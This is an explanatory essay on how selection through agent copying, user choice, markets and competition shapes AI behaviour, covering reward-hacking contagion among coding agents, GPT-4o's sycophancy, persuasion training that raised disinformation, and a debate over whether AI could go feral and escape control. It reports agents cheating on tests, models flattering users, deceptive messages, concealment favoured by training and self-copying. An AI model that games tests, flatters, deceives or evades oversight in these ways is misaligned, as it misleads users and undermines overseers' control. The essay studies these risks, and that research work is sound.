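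Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from one agent in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

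This contagion meets the three conditions for selection while the agents work on one problem. The agents varied in whether they cheated. Cheating had higher fitness because only cheats could pass the faulty test, and agents copied a cheat more often when the record labelled it accepted. Agents also came to resemble the teammates whose work they read, inheriting the method but writing their own code.

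Selection explains only part of the spread of cheating. Agents copied many cheats marked as rejected in the record, so success was not the only reason for copying. Agents also did not reliably copy honesty. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated when the record was empty. In the Price equation, this switch from honesty to cheating is part of the transmission term, and here it increased cheating, as selection did.

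Inheritance failed when agents moved to a new problem. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Elsewhere, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again later in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. For selection to last, agents would need a memory that passed on the habit better than these notes did.

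Honest solutions can dilute the cheating if the task allows them. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained some coding agents in a way that made them cheat, then showed their passing code to agents without that training. They derive a growth factor for cheating while it is still rare:

R = kθ/u

Here k is the number of examples each agent sees, θ is the chance that an agent cheats successfully after seeing exactly one cheat among them, and u is its success rate when it sees none. The share of cheats among passing submissions grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Suppose agents see five examples and θ is 10 percent. If they pass 80 percent of tasks honestly, R is 0.625 and cheating declines, but if they pass only 30 percent, R is about 1.7 and cheating spreads. The formula assumes that agents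 draw their examples at random and never invent the cheat themselves, but the experiments fit its main prediction. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats as code passed from agent to agent, while on hard tasks cheating persisted or grew in several of the chains.

Hu and colleagues also found that cheating can bring an agent more work. Several coordinating agents assigned tasks based partly on past test results, and they chose a cheating coder more often than the version of the same model that hadn't received the training that led to cheating. Where agents share their code, this extra work could expose more teammates to the cheat, even if the coordinator never cheats.

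### Teams that fail without selection

A group of agents can behave worse than a single agent even when no agent copies anything. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set one target for catching cases and another for cost, and no program could meet both. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager divided it among eight coders using the same model.

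With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. Coders tended to stay within their assigned modules, and teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm or try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted statistically for 84 percent of the gap between single agents and teams across the models, which supports diffusion of responsibility as the main cause. The explanation worked less well for a second task, a news recommender, where Mythos Preview's team scored only 3 points lower on safety than the single agent.

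Success did not cause any strategy to spread in these teams, and each run started afresh. The remedy also differs from one for contagion. Peer review and group chat did not reliably help, but teams usually matched single agents once one coder was responsible for the whole system's safety and the manager had written a safety specification. Vaid saw another failure without selection. A single agent with an empty record had no one to imitate, yet it cheated in 30 of 68 cases when it read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

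Selection could still act on such teams later. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks and found that the teams met business goals better but followed ethical specifications less well. A company that chose between them based on business goals alone would keep the teams, despite their weaker alignment.

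### What makes cooperation pay

Repeated dealings help cooperation because an agent can respond when its partner defects, but it has to recognise the defection. Zúñiga Bolívar tested this by reversing 10 percent of moves at random. In runs that used Claude Sonnet 4.6's standard strategies and started with an aggressive majority, aggressive agents won 12 percent of the time without these errors and 60 percent with them. An agent that retaliates for an accidental defection can start a feud with a partner that meant to cooperate.

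When agents rarely meet twice, reputation can sustain cooperation in place of repeated dealings. Image scoring, a simple version, raises an agent's standing when it helps and lowers it when it refuses. Vallinder and Hughes state that a strategy of helping only agents in good standing can resist defectors when qb > c, where q is the chance of knowing a partner's standing, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is what the helper gives up. In their game b is twice c, so agents would need to know the standing of more than half their partners. Under image scoring, however, agents who help everyone do just as well as those who refuse defectors, and if these unconditional helpers become common, defectors can return. More stable norms also consider the recipient's reputation, so that refusing a known defector doesn't lower an agent's own standing.

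AI agents seem to use such information. Donors in the main experiment could see up to three links of history, including how the recipient's previous partner had behaved. When Vallinder and Hughes shortened this to one link, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and no longer grew among Gemini agents. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* warns that classic models often assume central monitoring, which decentralised systems may lack. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) found that newer models generally assign reputations in ways that better support cooperation. However, nearly all the models' judgements varied with the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested. If agents disagree about who deserves help, a refusal that one sees as justified may look like defection to another.

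Being able to choose partners helps cooperators if they can find each other. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, cooperators that deal only among themselves get 3 points each, while the defectors, left to deal with one another, get 1 each. The evidence for AI agents mostly shows how partner choice can go wrong. The client in the bidding experiment chose between companies by their claims, and the coordinators studied by Hu and colleagues chose coders partly by a test that cheaters could pass.

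Sanctions have worked for some models and backfired for others. Vallinder and Hughes let donors spend resources to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's resources. Claude agents ended up richer on average with this option, although they punished in only 0.06 percent of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14 percent and ended up much poorer. The timing of a response to cheating matters as well as its strength. In Vaid's team chat, after an honest teammate's warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent copied one already recorded as accepted. Hu and colleagues reduced cheating by having a separate agent approve each submission, but this also led to some genuine solutions being rejected.

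All these conditions favour cooperation among the agents involved, which can harm everyone else. Pricing agents that meet repeatedly can punish each other for price cuts, and the colluders in Han and colleagues' game also succeeded by cooperating.

### From games to deployments

The laboratory results show that selection can occur even when a model's weights are fixed. Pilgrim and colleagues compared markets with a neutral version, and Vaid changed single lines of a record, so both have good causal evidence. But in most of these experiments, the researchers also created conditions that may or may not be common in real deployments. Pilgrim and colleagues had profitable prompts replace bankrupt ones. Vaid usually planted the first cheat and always used a problem that honest code could not pass. Many honest solutions pass in ordinary software work, so cheating should spread more slowly there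 than in Vaid's experiments.

Cheating rates from one model or setting also don't reliably predict rates in another. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in Vaid's tests, while Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85 percent of cases after seeing ten examples in one of Hu and colleagues' experiments. In the same experiment, GPT-5.5 cheated less than 1 percent of the time on its first attempt. When that attempt failed and it could try again with feedback, it cheated in about a quarter of cases, which a test allowing only one attempt would not have shown.

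Real systems have channels through which strategies could spread. Zong and colleagues describe two such systems. In CORAL, agents exchange attempts, notes and skills through shared memory, and in GEA, one agent's logs and failures guide updates to the rest. OpenAI's cybersecurity agents created their own channel by turning a package registry into a message board. A company that runs such a system could measure selection directly by logging which notes and prompts its agents reuse, and by having a comparison group reuse them at random. Without that comparison, the company couldn't tell whether a habit spreads because it succeeds or because the model tends to produce it anyway.

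## Selection by users, markets and developers

People select AI systems whenever they choose between them. Users go back to the chatbots they like, developers build on the versions that do well in trials, and customers and investors decide which developers can afford to train another model. These choices affect one another. A company records which answers users approve of, trains its next version to give more answers like them, checks that users like the result and releases it. Users' approval of that version then influences the next one. A harmful trait can spread through this loop without anyone wanting it if it pleases the people who are choosing and the harm comes later or falls on someone else.

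### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

For a few days in April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made ChatGPT flatter its users far more than OpenAI had intended. The update also led it to validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company combines several reward signals in training, which cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the model's memory and data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

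Before release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured flattery. OpenAI sided with the users and launched, which it later called the wrong decision. By the first Sunday, staff could see that there was a problem. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

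OpenAI used user approval both as a reward in training and as a test before release. Flattery raised both scores, so the user trial was poorly suited to catching the mistake. The expert testers' unease did not depend on user approval, so it was more informative than its small weight in the decision suggests. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with a model trained without users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It has since added tests for flattery and promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

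Users' attachment to a model can lead its developer to keep it available longer than planned. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but so many users objected that it restored the model for paying subscribers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, again over protests. The protests don't show that these users wanted flattery, because they were defending the version without the April update, and many valued its warmth or had grown used to it.

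### Do people prefer flattery?

The best controlled evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The 11 models tested endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side 51 percent of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

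Three experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got the approving version rated its answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher. They also left the conversation 25 percent more convinced that they were right and 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. The other two experiments used imagined conflicts and found effects in the same direction.

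Participants did not seem to recognise the flattery, which makes it hard for users to select against it. In the 2025 preprint of the study, Cheng and colleagues report that people described the approving version as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one.

The experiments are weaker evidence about how people would choose between a flattering model and a balanced one. The disapproving version had instructions to treat the user's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some participants may simply have disliked being blamed. Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral version, partly because readers often took neutral answers as approval. They also measured intentions after one conversation, not whether anyone came back.

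Even a modest difference would matter if it lasted. Suppose two chatbots start with equal numbers of users and attract no new ones, but the flattering one keeps 13 percent more of its users each month. After a year, it has 81 percent of the two chatbots' remaining users. However, a rating on a seven-point scale does not translate directly into monthly retention, and people might tire of constant praise.

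### Moloch's Bargain

Companies can also train a model on an audience's choices between competing messages. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) did this in three simulated markets. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which Moloch stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

In the sales market, a model wrote pitches for electronic products from their Amazon descriptions. In the election market, it wrote campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and in the social media market, it wrote posts about news articles. Each market had 1,024 texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o-mini played the audience of 20 fictional characters. Each character read two competing messages, wrote down its thoughts and picked one of the messages.

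El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model on whichever of two messages most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. Text feedback did the same but also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought of both messages. GPT-4o then checked messages from before and after training for false claims and other harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback, including each trained model's win rate against its untrained version.

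| Harmful content | Qwen's win rate | Qwen's harmful messages, before and after | Llama's win rate | Llama's harmful messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9%, 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Elections: populism | 53.0% | 26.7%, 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7%, 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8%, 5.5% |
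| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 57.5% | 1.6%, 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0%, 1.4% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the figure in the news article was at least 78.

El and Zou summarise the results more dramatically, reporting a 6.3 percent increase in sales with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 percent gain in vote share with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populism, and a 7.5 percent increase in engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split in head-to-head contests, whereas the increases in harm are relative to rates that were mostly low. The sales and election figures also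 combine results from different training runs. The run that gained 6.3 points in sales raised misrepresentation by 5.7 percent, from 2.28 to 2.41 percent of messages.

Deception can explain only a small part of the increase in win rates. With text feedback, Llama's misrepresentation rose by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if every additional deceptive pitch was certain to win, and an honest one would have won half the time, this would have added less than 0.2 points to the win rate, which rose by 5.9. By the same reasoning, deception accounts for at most 1.6 points of Qwen's 7.5-point gain on social media. The rest must have come from other changes, such as a more persuasive style, so deception looks mostly like a correlated trait. If so, a company could filter out the false claims without losing much of its advantage.

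The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. The models' win rates rose again, and so did misrepresentation and populism on average. But election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

A simulated audience is a reasonable guide to first impressions. In 925 comparisons, human readers preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions 56.2 percent of the time, very close to the simulated rate. But neither audience received the products, whereas real customers can return a watch case falsely described as silicone, warn others and stop buying from the seller. El and Zou accept that people who know more than the text tells them might punish invented claims. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen messages would help separate the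 effect of the audience's choices from that of further training.

Real markets could come to resemble the simulation as people hand their shopping to AI assistants. A seller's model would then be trying to persuade another model, much as in the experiment. Whether honesty was profitable would depend on how well the assistants checked claims and remembered who had made false ones.

### A drift with no single culprit

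Competition also acts on whole companies. Hendrycks expects corporate and military rivalry to favour handing control to AI. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021) describes how this could end in disaster with no single system to blame.

Critch imagines software that manages companies better than people do. Firms that refuse to use it fall behind, so almost every firm adopts it. The automated firms begin to trade mainly with one another, too quickly for regulators to follow, and their goals drift towards maximum production. People get cheap goods, so it is hard to prove harm in court. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on these firms and cannot stop them. The firms eventually use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

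Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves instead of being bypassed, and it ends the same way each time. The outcome depends more on the pressure to produce than on who takes which step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. Correcting one company's AI may therefore achieve little, because another company will take the step the first declined. Critch also favors reducing the competitive pressure and creating ways for companies to cooperate.

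Critics reply that the story relies on ordinary misalignment. A firm whose AI really served its owners could automate, trade and invest as efficiently as any rival, then spend the proceeds on what the owners wanted, including food and clean water. Critch answers that alignment comes in degrees and competition gradually reduces it. A board may want its automated chief executive to consult it regularly but give this up because rivals have. Every board might prefer that all of them kept the consultations, but a board that kept them alone would be at a competitive disadvantage.

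Much of this disagreement is about how much serving people slows a firm's growth. If a firm that ignores human wishes grows 1 percent faster per year than the rest, it needs about 460 years to go from 1 percent of the economy to half, but with a 50 percent advantage it needs only 12. Critch agrees that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny but expects the early advantage of ignoring their wishes to be larger, since consulting people is slow. No measurement settles this, and Critch offers the stories as scenarios, not evidence-based forecasts.

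### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI developers face a version of the boards' problem when they decide how cautious they can be. In 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

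Anthropic dropped that unilateral promise in February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The main reason Anthropic gives is a collective action problem. If one developer paused and the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

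Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons in its announcement. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, so tests could not establish whether a model was safe or dangerous. Governments had shifted their focus towards competitiveness, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic also introduced regular public risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances.

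Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence of a significant lead. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic's own measures fall short of theirs. This resembles reciprocity in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But in a close race with several competitors, a single careless one is enough to release Anthropic from both promises, and could release every other developer too if they all adopted the same terms.

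The decision is good evidence of how Anthropic perceives the pressure, but weaker evidence of selection. No developer had paused and failed as a result. Anthropic changed its policy in anticipation, which can remove a cautious trait from an industry faster than bankruptcies could. Companies also have an interest in presenting convenient changes as forced. In City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, similarly describes the company as understanding the stakes but "locked in a race to get there first".

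Harsher criticism came on November 18, 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, and other signatories published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using safety branding to court investors and the public "even as it has quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories range from Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. Anthropic announced the February change and explained it at length, so "quietly" is a poor description, but the new promise is plainly weaker than the old one.

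The statement came out the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, in time for investors to act on it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the company raised more than $81 billion, the largest such sale on record. Investors who fully shared the critics' concerns might still have bought, because shareholders receive the profits but share the risk with everyone else.

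Other developers have also loosened their rules. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. These reversals are what we would expect if Critch's argument is right, but demand from governments could have produced them without much pressure from rivals.

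### Selection against harm

People can also select against harmful systems. Buyers can leave, courts can award damages, insurers can raise premiums or refuse cover, and regulators can fine a company or ban a product. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive sales practices, and El and Zou think the invented claim about silicone could violate it.

Suppose a deceptive pitch earns a seller an extra $1 per customer. If one customer in 200 wins damages, deception loses money once the average award exceeds $200. If one in 20,000 wins, the average award has to exceed $20,000. Legal pressure therefore works best when victims notice the harm, can trace it to a company and can afford to sue. Someone who damages a friendship by following a flattering chatbot's advice may not meet any of these conditions.

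Developers sometimes set limits. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election content, the company's system rejected the job, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement. Caution can also spread between developers. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks. Unlike a voluntary pledge, a law also binds a company's competitors, at least where it applies. But these laws mainly require developers to publish how they assess and manage risks, which is much less than requiring them to pause.

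It is hard to tell what legal pressure achieves. For example, families sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over the deaths of users who were minors, and in late 2025 the company stopped people under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. But regulators, politicians and journalists were criticising the company at the same time, so it might have set the limit without the lawsuits.

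The limit also left the chatbots available to adults and did not remove whatever made them appealing. If the traits that harmed younger users also kept adults coming back, adults' choices would still have favoured those traits.

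## Whether AI development is evolution by natural selection

Training, markets and copying among agents can all meet the three conditions for selection. Some researchers therefore expect AI development to work like evolution in nature, and so to produce traits that evolution gave many animals, such as a drive to survive and to take resources from others. Their critics accept that the conditions hold but expect something closer to dog breeding, because people still choose which systems to copy.

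### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection can act on AI systems because they vary, pass on traits and differ in how widely they spread. He says competition will make that selection strong, perhaps strong enough to override developers' intentions. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish, because natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.

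Hendrycks expects variation because an army, a company and a private user want different things from an AI, and because a group of different models usually makes better decisions than a single model. AI systems can inherit traits without reproducing, since even a model trained from scratch uses the architecture, data and training environments that worked for earlier models. Some systems spread further because they are more useful, but others may spread because they only appear useful or are hard to switch off. An operator who has built a business around one system will keep it longer than a system that is easy to remove.

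Hendrycks expects selection to be strong because caution puts firms and AI agents at a competitive disadvantage. A firm that lets AI make its decisions saves time and money, its rivals follow, and after months without an error they all stop checking the decisions. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it will generally do better. AI generations could also last minutes instead of decades, which would allow a great deal of selection within a few years.

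This part of the argument has the least support. Fast generations help a harmful trait spread only if the trait has an advantage in each generation. Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety, citing the move from programs like Deep Blue, the 1997 chess computer whose rules engineers could read, to neural networks that perform better but are much harder to inspect. Developers did trade transparency for performance, but it doesn't follow that the systems became more selfish. In the paper, Hendrycks claims only that natural selection "may be a dominant force" in AI development, while course slides by Hendrycks (2024) call some misalignment "inevitable given natural selection".

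The reasons for expecting selfishness come from biology. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs would soon disappear. Animals do evolve to help relatives, or partners who return the favour, but Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people. We are not related to AI systems, and systems far more capable than us might gain little from our help. It would also not be enough for some developers to build altruistic AI, since less altruistic systems would outcompete it. Hendrycks allows, however, that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition.

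### Two meanings of "selfish"

Hendrycks defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that increases the spread of an agent's own information, often at others' expense, whatever the agent's motives. When an AI automates a task and a person loses their job, Hendrycks often counts that as selfish even though nobody intended harm. Altruism in this evolutionary sense is behaviour that reduces an agent's reproductive success and increases someone else's. In everyday speech, we call people altruistic when they act out of concern for others, regardless of how that affects their number of descendants.

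An agent can be selfish in one sense and not in the other, as these imagined assistants show.

| Motive | Behaviour that gains the agent copies | Behaviour that costs the agent copies |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for the user | Gives honest advice, so users keep it | Tells lonely users to spend less time with it, so they leave |
| Concern for itself | Flatters users in order to stay in use | Steals computing power, so its developer withdraws it |

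The honest adviser is selfish by the evolutionary definition if we drop the words "often at others' expense". The thief has selfish motives, but its behaviour reduces its own fitness. Many systems would fit neither row, because they have no concern for anyone.

How much the argument proves depends on the sense of "selfish". Selection favours behaviour that gains an agent copies, almost by definition. But if that is all "selfish" means, a world of selfish AI systems could consist entirely of honest advisers. To reach an alarming conclusion, Hendrycks has to show that AI systems gain copies by harming people, and this depends on what users, companies and governments reward. He gives reasons to expect it, such as the advantage of appearing useful, but they concern AI markets and do not follow from evolution in general. Hendrycks is right, though, that a system can do harm without a selfish motive.

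### More and less Darwinian processes

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but object that Hendrycks uses the term in two ways. To show that it applies to AI, Hendrycks needs only variation, inheritance and differences in fitness. But the prediction that AI will be selfish depends on blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the minimal conditions can hold under either kind of selection, but think the difference is crucial to which traits spread.

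Dogs are their main example. In many breeds, people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so meekness and obedience spread. The competition was as harsh as any in the wild, but it produced nearly the opposite of what Hendrycks predicts.

Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, in which being Darwinian is a matter of degree along several dimensions. One is reproductive specialisation, the division between parts that reproduce, like egg cells, and parts that do not, like skin cells. Another is the smoothness of the fitness landscape. In a smooth landscape, small changes to an organism make small differences to its success, so a population can improve gradually.

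| Dimension | Clearly Darwinian case | AI development today |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with occasional errors | Copies of a model are exact, but its successor may differ greatly |
| Source of variation | Small, undirected changes | Mostly changes that developers hope will help |
| Fitness landscape | Smooth, so populations move gradually | Redesigns allow large jumps |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Also from rivals, through open models and shared methods |
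| Reproductive specialisation | High | Low, since developers can build on any copy |
| Success due to an individual's own traits | High | Partial, since price and marketing also matter |
| Direction of selection | Blind | Developers, users and regulators choose |

Boudry and Friederich do not place AI on reproductive specialisation or on success due to an individual's own traits, so those two entries are rough estimates. Hendrycks's own example of evolving web browsers illustrates how success can depend on something other than an individual's traits. Internet Explorer survived partly because Microsoft prevented users from removing it.

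Most of these differences offer little reassurance. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection is weaker when innovations pass freely between lineages, but they acknowledge that bacteria also swap genes across lineages. Bacteria still readily evolve drug resistance. Designers can also make large jumps, which could make harmful change faster. The domestication argument therefore depends almost entirely on the direction of selection, which Boudry and Friederich also consider the most important dimension.

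Their test for domestication is whether humans control reproduction. House cats pass only partly, because most choose their own mates. AI systems pass so far, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making varied copies of itself. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing while still controlling their reproduction.

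Competition could still lead companies to select badly. Boudry and Friederich reply that air travel and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. After the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor and that its engineers understand it less well. Harm from a chatbot can also be hard to trace, whereas everyone notices a plane crash and knows whose plane it was.

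### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, renewed the warning in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They consider systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domestication and going feral. Müller and colleagues think AI may soon move towards the ecosystem scenario.

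Tierra was a confined, simulated ecosystem in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Without anyone choosing the winners, parasites evolved that exploited other programs, and then parasites of those parasites. A replicator doesn't need to be intelligent to do harm. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the paper, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects.

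Müller and colleagues also doubt that breeding AI is as safe as breeding animals. Farmers selected for traits such as fur colour and milk production, which did not affect their control over the herd. Cognitive ability, which developers select for in AI, could help a system deceive or evade them.

Their most distinctive claim is that any imperfect control of reproduction selects for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose programs copy themselves across the internet, and each month defenders delete 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only 50 percent of a rare kind that hides better. If the survivors of both kinds multiply at the same rate, the ratio of better-hidden to ordinary copies rises 50-fold each month. Starting at one copy in 10,000, the better-hidden kind makes up 0.5 percent of the population after one month, 20 percent after two and 93 percent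 after three. If the defenders deleted only 90 percent of the ordinary copies, it would make up about 1 percent after three months.

Stricter control that still misses some copies can therefore select faster for escape. It also leaves fewer copies alive, and may delete the last hidden copy before hidden copies can spread. The calculation assumes that programs multiply without permission and pass on their ability to hide. Where people make every copy, a system cannot gain by evading control of its reproduction, but it can gain by passing inspections it should have failed.

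### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry answered in PNAS in July 2026 with *Domesticated, not feral*, which summarizes arguments from an earlier, longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* Boudry agrees that blind evolution of AI would be dangerous but thinks Müller and colleagues overstate how close it is.

On intelligence, Boudry points out that decades of selecting chess computers for ability have not made them harder to control. The comparison is weak, because a chess program considers only moves on a board, while developers now reward agents for getting around obstacles in real computer systems. Still, Müller and colleagues have not shown that control must decline as ability grows. In the OpenAI test described earlier, the newer GPT-6 Astra kept to its authorised target more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol.

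The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that AI systems already deceive people and that this undermines efforts to select safe ones. Boudry attributes most such behaviour to models continuing the kind of story they are placed in, and adds that companies retrain models that deceive, so deception lowers fitness. In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that real deception requires the deceiver to have something at stake. A moth with false eyes on its wings intends nothing, but its genes spread if the trick works. Boudry says a deployed language model has no such stake.

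That goes too far, since misleading behaviour can affect which models and habits survive. Flattery helped OpenAI's April 2025 update through its user trial, and the models in the experiment that Lo and Zhao cite learned to hide what trainers penalised. Neither case requires a model that wants to survive. This also weakens an earlier reply by Boudry and Friederich, who called the argument circular because an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish. Their reply applies to stories about a scheming AI but not to concealment that training favours directly. They are more convincing when they say that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

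If some AI systems did go feral, Boudry expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses have spread for decades, and some rewrite their own code, but defenders have always caught up before every computer was infected. Boudry expects well-behaved AI systems to hunt feral ones in the same way, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

The comparison with computer viruses is of limited use because programmers make most of the improvements to viruses. In their joint paper, Boudry and Friederich list most viruses as only marginally Darwinian, since they copy themselves without mutating. The history of viruses therefore shows that defenders can keep up with human attackers, but it is weak evidence about programs that evolve by themselves. Feral AI would also differ from a parasite, which dies if it kills off its hosts, because it would depend on people only as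 long as it needed them to run its computers and power stations. Boudry acknowledges that humans drove many large animals extinct, but replies that feral AI would face a capable opponent in domesticated AI.

One reader supported Boudry's essay by pointing out that feral dogs are not wolves, because they keep many of the traits that people bred into their ancestors. An escaped AI might likewise start out fairly docile, although selection could then change it much faster than it changes dogs.

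PNAS published *Reply to Boudry*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), alongside Boudry's letter. They say that models have already copied themselves in tests, which could make an ecosystem possible even though the ability did not itself evolve. They also argue that when experts disagree and the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, regulators should base their decisions on the worst outcome. Boudry answers that excessive precaution can kill people too, citing restrictions on nuclear power that prolonged the use of fossil fuels. But Boudry accepts an exception for risks both catastrophic and irreversible, so this part of the dispute is mostly about whether AI poses such a risk.

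### Three hard cases

OpenAI controlled every copy of GPT-4o, so by Boudry and Friederich's test the model was domesticated, yet users' attachment to it kept it available longer than the company had planned. Darwin called something similar "unconscious selection", in which people favour certain animals without planning a breed. The episode is also a mild example of Hendrycks's prediction that some systems will last longer because removing them is painful, which can happen even if the system has no goal of surviving. But OpenAI eventually retired the model, and nothing in the episode gave an advantage to a model that sought power. Users' attachment seems more likely to favour charming models than dominant ones.

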